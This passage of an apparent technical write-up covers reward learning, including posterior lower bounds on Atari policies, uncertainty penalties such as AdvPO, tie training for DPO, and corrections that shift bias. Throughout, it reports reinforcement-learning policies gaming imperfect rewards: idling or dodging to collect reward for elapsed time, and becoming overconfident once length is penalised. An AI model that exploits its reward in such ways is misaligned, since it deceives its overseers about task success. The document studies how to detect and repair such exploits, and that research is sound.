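| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 24.3 to 56.0 | 842.5 | 10.8 to 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 45.1 to 150.5 | 3.8 | 20.6 to 63.8 |

The idle policy scored 0 in every game. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean and the lower bound both correctly rank it last. These were the easier cases, because idling did not prolong survival. An idle car in Enduro lasts about as long as one driven by policy A, and an idle player in Space Invaders soon gets shot.

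In Beam Rider, the idle policy has the highest mean, but its lower bound is far below that of any real policy, so the bound gives a clear warning. Under the average reward, D receives about 0.019 per step and the idle policy about 0.001, so the reward does distinguish playing from idling. The idle policy has the higher mean only because it lasts 34 times as long. Its lower bound is so low because idling earns a slightly positive reward per step under some sampled weights and a slightly negative one under others, and these small differences become huge over 99,994 steps.

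The Seaquest posterior does not reveal the problem. The idle policy's lower bound, 842.5, is 33 times the highest lower bound of any real policy. The average reward per step is 0.025 for the idle policy, the same as for C and D. The lower bounds per step are almost as similar across policies, at 0.008 for the idle policy and 0.010 to 0.011 for the others. Under nearly all the sampled weights, the learned reward did little more than count time steps.

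The Breakout result is mixed. The idle policy, which never releases the ball, has a lower bound below those of B, C and D but above that of A, which scores a couple of points. Brown and colleagues also evaluated a policy trained on the most probable reward. It scored 401, almost ten times as much as D, and had a mean of 98.2 but a lower bound of −370.2. A builder who chose policies by the lower bound would have rejected this policy, the best one, and ranked the idle policy above it.

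The ranked plays hardly reached the upper rows of bricks, so the labels did not establish whether hitting them was good or bad. A low bound can therefore mean that behaviour is unfamiliar, and someone has to check whether it is also bad.

### The same test at equal length

Comparing recordings of equal length removes the advantage that better players get from surviving longer. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several styles, and Brown and colleagues computed the mean return of each full game and of its first 600 steps.

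| Style of play | Score | Steps | Mean return, whole play | Mean return, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Fires without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Hides | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Flees | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 31.3 |
| Misses on purpose | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 |

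Over whole plays, the reward ranks hiding second and missing on purpose third. Over the first 600 steps, it ranks the three highest-scoring plays in the top three, although two are in the wrong order. (The scores are for whole plays, so the order at 600 steps may have been different.) The reward therefore responds to skill. But missing every alien still earns 63% as much as playing well, so a policy can gain a lot just by staying alive.

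The reward also correctly ranked four human plays of Beam Rider, each 1,000 steps long. The good play had a mean return of 12.4 and the bad play 10.7. The play in which the player moved and fired but tried not to hit anything had a mean return of 8.4, and the one in which the player steered into enemy bullets had 6.6.

Equal length did not expose every error, however. Brown and colleagues took the first 2,000 steps of three Beam Rider policies.

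| Policy | Score | Mean return | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game score | 2,135.2 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 649.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Exploits an earlier learned reward by dodging | 2.2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |

The policy trained on the learned reward has nearly twice the predicted return of the policy trained on the game score, but earns less than a third as many points. The lower bound on its return is also higher, so the posterior does not reveal the problem. Optimising an imperfect reward should produce this mismatch, which a test on ordinary recordings would not have shown. Over whole games, the policy trained on the learned reward still scores about twice as much as D, because it survives more than three times as long.

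The learned reward for Enduro may have a similar error, which the paper doesn't discuss. A good human drive had a game score of 177 and a mean return of 246.7 under the learned reward. Policy A had a game score of 7.3 over almost the same number of steps, but a higher mean return of 324.7. If both returns come from the same posterior, the reward depends on some difference between human driving and a trained agent's. All twelve ranked plays came from trained agents, so the labels never compared the two.

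### Why the posterior can miss a bad policy

The posterior represents only uncertainty about w, so it can't show that the encoder has lost a feature, as happened with the shooting game's blended encoder. Seaquest's problem was milder, since adding one ranking corrected the idle policy's return. The features must already have distinguished idling from playing, but the posterior gave almost no probability to the weights that used this distinction. This may be partly because the prior rules out many rewards that penalise elapsed time, and because the encoder's temporal-distance task probably made time easy to read from the features.

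Brown and colleagues compared their posterior with two other ways of estimating uncertainty, neither of which used a frozen encoder. One was an ensemble of five reward networks, trained from different random starting weights on different excerpts of the same plays. The other was dropout, which switches off a random half of the last-layer weights in training and when the network scores a play. Scoring each play with 50 random choices of weights gives 50 estimates of its return.

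The table gives the idle policy's lower bound, followed by the lowest bound among A to D. The idle policy's bound should be the lower of the two. The two methods' scales are not comparable.

| Game | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −5,644 / −304 | −3,386 / −1.5 |
| Breakout | −95,987 / −2,140 | 3,912 / 5.2 |
| Enduro | −3,876 / −157 | 850 / 398 |
| Seaquest | −28,210 / −889 | 10,479 / 49.5 |
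| Space Invaders | −312 / −137 | −8.6 / 0.8 |

The ensemble passes this test in all five games and dropout passes in two. But in Breakout and Seaquest, the ensemble also gave the highest mean return to A, the worst of the four real policies. Its rewards in those games seem to penalise elapsed time, which lowers the return for both idling and good play. When Brown and colleagues trained a policy on the ensemble's reward in Seaquest, it scored 0, compared with 735 for the better of their own two rewards. The builder also has to check that the reward ranks real policies correctly, because it can pass the idle test for the wrong reason.

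Dropout failed badly in the other three games. Its reward also led to scores of 0 in Seaquest and only 53 in Breakout, although it produced the best Beam Rider policy of any method, with 7,243 points.

### Repairing the reward with added rankings

A bad policy found by the test is also a useful training example. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added a 3,000-step recording of idling to the ranked plays and sampled the weights again. In Breakout, they added one play by the idle policy, ranked below the original twelve, and one by the optimised policy, ranked above them. The encoder stayed frozen in both games. Each cell in the last two columns gives the mean return and then the 5% lower bound.

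| Game and policy | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, B | 827 | 53.6 / 24.1 | 3.7 / 2.0 |
| Seaquest, C | 872 | 56.0 / 25.4 | 3.8 / 2.1 |
| Seaquest, D | 888 | 55.8 / 25.3 | 3.2 / 1.5 |
| Seaquest, idle | 0 | 2,471.6 / 842.5 | −321.7 / −578.2 |
| Breakout, D | 41 | 13.9 / 6.2 | 26.3 / 17.1 |
| Breakout, optimised | 401 | 98.2 / −370.2 | 606.8 / 289.1 |
| Breakout, idle | 0 | 41.2 / 1.0 | −5.0 / −13.5 |

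The repair put the idle policy last in both games and the optimised Breakout policy first. In Seaquest, D's return fell by 94%, which suggests that most of it had been reward for time passing. The repaired reward now ranks D below B and C, although D has the highest score. Their scores are close, so the error is small, but it shows why the builder should check the good policies again after correcting the reward for a bad one.

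Brown and colleagues tested the repaired rewards on the same idle policy that had supplied the added play. They do not report training a policy on either one, so optimisation might still find another exploit. The repair also conflicts with their prior if the builder applies the prior mechanically. Under the prior, the lowest-ranked play cannot have a negative return, and the repair gives that rank to an idle play. The averages under the repaired rewards are negative, so this condition apparently did not apply to the added plays. A builder who copies the method should drop the condition or keep it on the original lowest-ranked play.

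The length of the added recording can matter too. In the shooting game, ranking a 100-second idle play below A requires a > 40b, where a is the weight on hits and b the weight on seconds. The weights a = 1 and b = 0.02 satisfy this, giving returns of 2 for the idle play and 2.4 for A. But with these weights, a policy that hides for 1,000 seconds earns 20, more than C's 10.8. The builder should therefore include an idle play about as long as the longest one the policy could produce.

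### When the encoder has to change

More labels are enough when the last layer has merely weighted the features wrongly. Fitting the new label does not prove this, because 64 weights can fit almost any order of thirteen plays. A better test has three parts:

1. Refit the last layer with the added plays.
2. Score new recordings of the same fault, and of a related one. After adding an idle play, for example, record a policy that moves around but never fires.
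3. Check that the ordinary policies are still in the right order, then optimise the reward again.

If the refitted reward passes, the encoder can stay frozen. If the correction works only on the recording it came from, the last layer has probably memorised that recording, and adding a few varied examples may help. If every correction makes the reward worse somewhere else, as happened with the blended encoder, the encoder is probably the problem.

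If even a flexible probe can't separate the good recordings from the bad, the builder has to retrain the encoder or add the missing feature by hand. Retraining makes the old last-layer weights meaningless, because they refer to the old features. The preferences are still usable, so the builder can refit the last layer on all of them and repeat the tests.

### Penalising uncertainty during training

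Language-model developers can also use the last layer's uncertainty while a policy trains, to stop the policy from moving towards answers that the preference data barely covers. Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested an early version of this in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). They trained the whole reward model rather than freezing the encoder, but their uncertainty estimate treats the features as fixed once that training ends.

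For an answer with features φ, the estimate is

U = b √(φᵀ M⁻¹ φ), with M = λI + Σ φφᵀ

where the sum runs over every answer in the preference data and b sets the size of the penalty. U is small when the training answers vary a lot in the direction of φ and large when they don't. It resembles the posterior standard deviation from the Laplace approximation, but M adds up single answers instead of differences between answers. This can hide some uncertainty. If every training answer is polite, M treats politeness as well covered, although no label has compared a polite answer with a rude one.

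To check the uncertainty estimate, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of a person to label the preferences for training a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They then trained a policy on the smaller model's reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded both rewards every ten steps. On dialogue and on summaries, the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. The estimated uncertainty generally grew as the gap between the two rewards widened. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries.

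The simplest way to use U is to subtract it from each answer's reward. Zhang and colleagues also proposed AdvPO, which applies the penalty to the policy as a whole. Let g be the average features of the policy's answers minus those of some acceptable reference answers. The policy's worst-case advantage over the references, across all plausible last-layer weights, is

w·g − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

The second term is never larger than the average of separate penalties on the same feature differences, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. AdvPO is therefore less conservative and leaves the policy more room to improve.

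In a further experiment, they trained reward models on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human judges compared the resulting policies. Each cell gives the share of wins, then the share of losses, and the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer against plain PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
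| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The penalties helped, but much of AdvPO's lead on summaries came from the reference answers. When PPO also received those answers, the lead fell from 57 points to 16.

Like the posterior, these penalties can't detect a lost feature. A large penalty can also block unfamiliar behaviour that is better, such as the optimised Breakout policy before its repair.

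### Training on ties

An uncertainty penalty leaves the reward as it is, but another kind of repair adds training pairs that show a cue should not matter. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call this tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study DPO, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In their theory, the features are fixed and DPO reduces to the same logistic regression as fitting a last layer on a frozen encoder.

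Let x again be the feature difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. When the predicted differences in reward are small, the gradient of the loss for one pair is roughly −(1/2 − w·x/4)x. Setting its average to zero gives

w = 2Σ⁻¹μ

where μ is the average of x and Σ is the average of xxᵀ. A cue that people don't care about can get weight in two ways. Preferred answers may simply have more of it, which makes its entry in μ nonzero, or it may vary together with something people do care about, which links the two in Σ. More pairs from the same source only estimate this w more precisely, so they don't remove the cue's weight.

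A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in the cue. The builder picks the "preferred" one at random. On average, ties contribute nothing to μ, but they add to Σ in the direction of the cue, which shrinks the cue's weight. Under the simplest assumptions, if a quarter of the pairs are ties and the cue's variance is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the cue's weight falls to at most 37.5% of its original size.

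In the shooting game, a tie could pair two plays that have equal hits but differ in length by 80 seconds. Adding this tie in both orders and refitting with the squared penalty at λ = 1 raises the weight on a hit from 0.41 to 0.66 and lowers the weight on ten seconds of survival from 0.41 to 0.02. The idle play's return falls from 4.1 to 0.2, below A's 1.4. With the blended encoder, the same tie would shrink the only weight, which would lower the reward for hits as well as for time.

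Moya and colleagues also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, correlated with quality in the training data. Ordinary DPO chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, but only 64% when the researchers reversed these misleading correlations. With ties, accuracy stayed at 92% on similar data and rose to 87% under the reversal.

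Some ties help much more than others. If the reward already scores the two answers equally, training on the tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the ties on which the current model's scores differ most. It proves that, with fixed features and some assumptions about how the ties vary, this is the best choice on average among methods that use only the scores.

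The rule was tested on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA, so its features could change. On a hotel task, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In another task, the safer answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties. A builder with a frozen encoder can apply the rule with very little computation, since finding the difference for each candidate takes one multiplication of w by stored features.

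The difficult part is knowing that two answers are equally good. The hotel and emoji experiments used cues that the researchers controlled. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the method, pointed out that people can only match answers on how good they look after careful inspection. The reply was that ties indeed can't take a model beyond that standard, but would still reduce its reliance on how good answers look at a glance. A false tie can do harm by teaching the reward to ignore a real difference.

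Reweighting the existing preferences requires no new pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each training pair affected a 9-billion-parameter reward model's errors on three parts of a benchmark, RM-Bench. They then gave more weight to pairs that would reduce the model's bias towards long, heavily formatted answers, and retrained it. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where the better answer had the plainer style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it had the fancier one. Overall accuracy barely changed. The bias shrank but did not disappear. Accuracy also fell on prompts about safety that the model should answer, a side effect the researchers traced to a small group of training pairs.

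### When removing one bias strengthens another

A repair that reduces one bias can make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an already trained 8-billion-parameter reward model. To discourage long answers, they subtracted λ reward points for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments). They ran four random seeds for each λ value of 0, 4 and 8. They did not test whether freezing the reward model's encoder makes a difference.

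| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and its tendency to give in to users did not change beyond the margin of error. Training without the penalty had left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both problems.

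Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so a shorter, more confident answer scores higher on both counts. That fits the results, but shorter answers also leave less room for working out a fact. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and accuracy drops much more than confidence rises. Under either explanation, a builder who measured only length would have thought the repair had worked.

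They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show what a correction will do after optimisation. The proof constructs four cases with the same learned reward, correction, true reward and test data, but different starting policies. Every score computed from the test data is therefore identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward. After optimisation, however, the correction works without side effects in one case, works with side effects in another, shifts the policy to a different bias in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth.

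Published corrections can also have this problem. One method adjusts rewards so that they no longer correlate with length across a whole set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues retested it on five reward models, using AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot prompts. The average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original. On a set of maths problems, the correction lowered best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points for one model.

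This kind of correction is easy with a last layer on a frozen encoder, because the builder can remove the component of w that lies along a length probe. The policy will then optimise whatever remains. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward with at least two different starting models, using best-of-N or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included all the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. Best-of-N requires no policy training, so a builder with few labels can run this check before training a policy on the reward.
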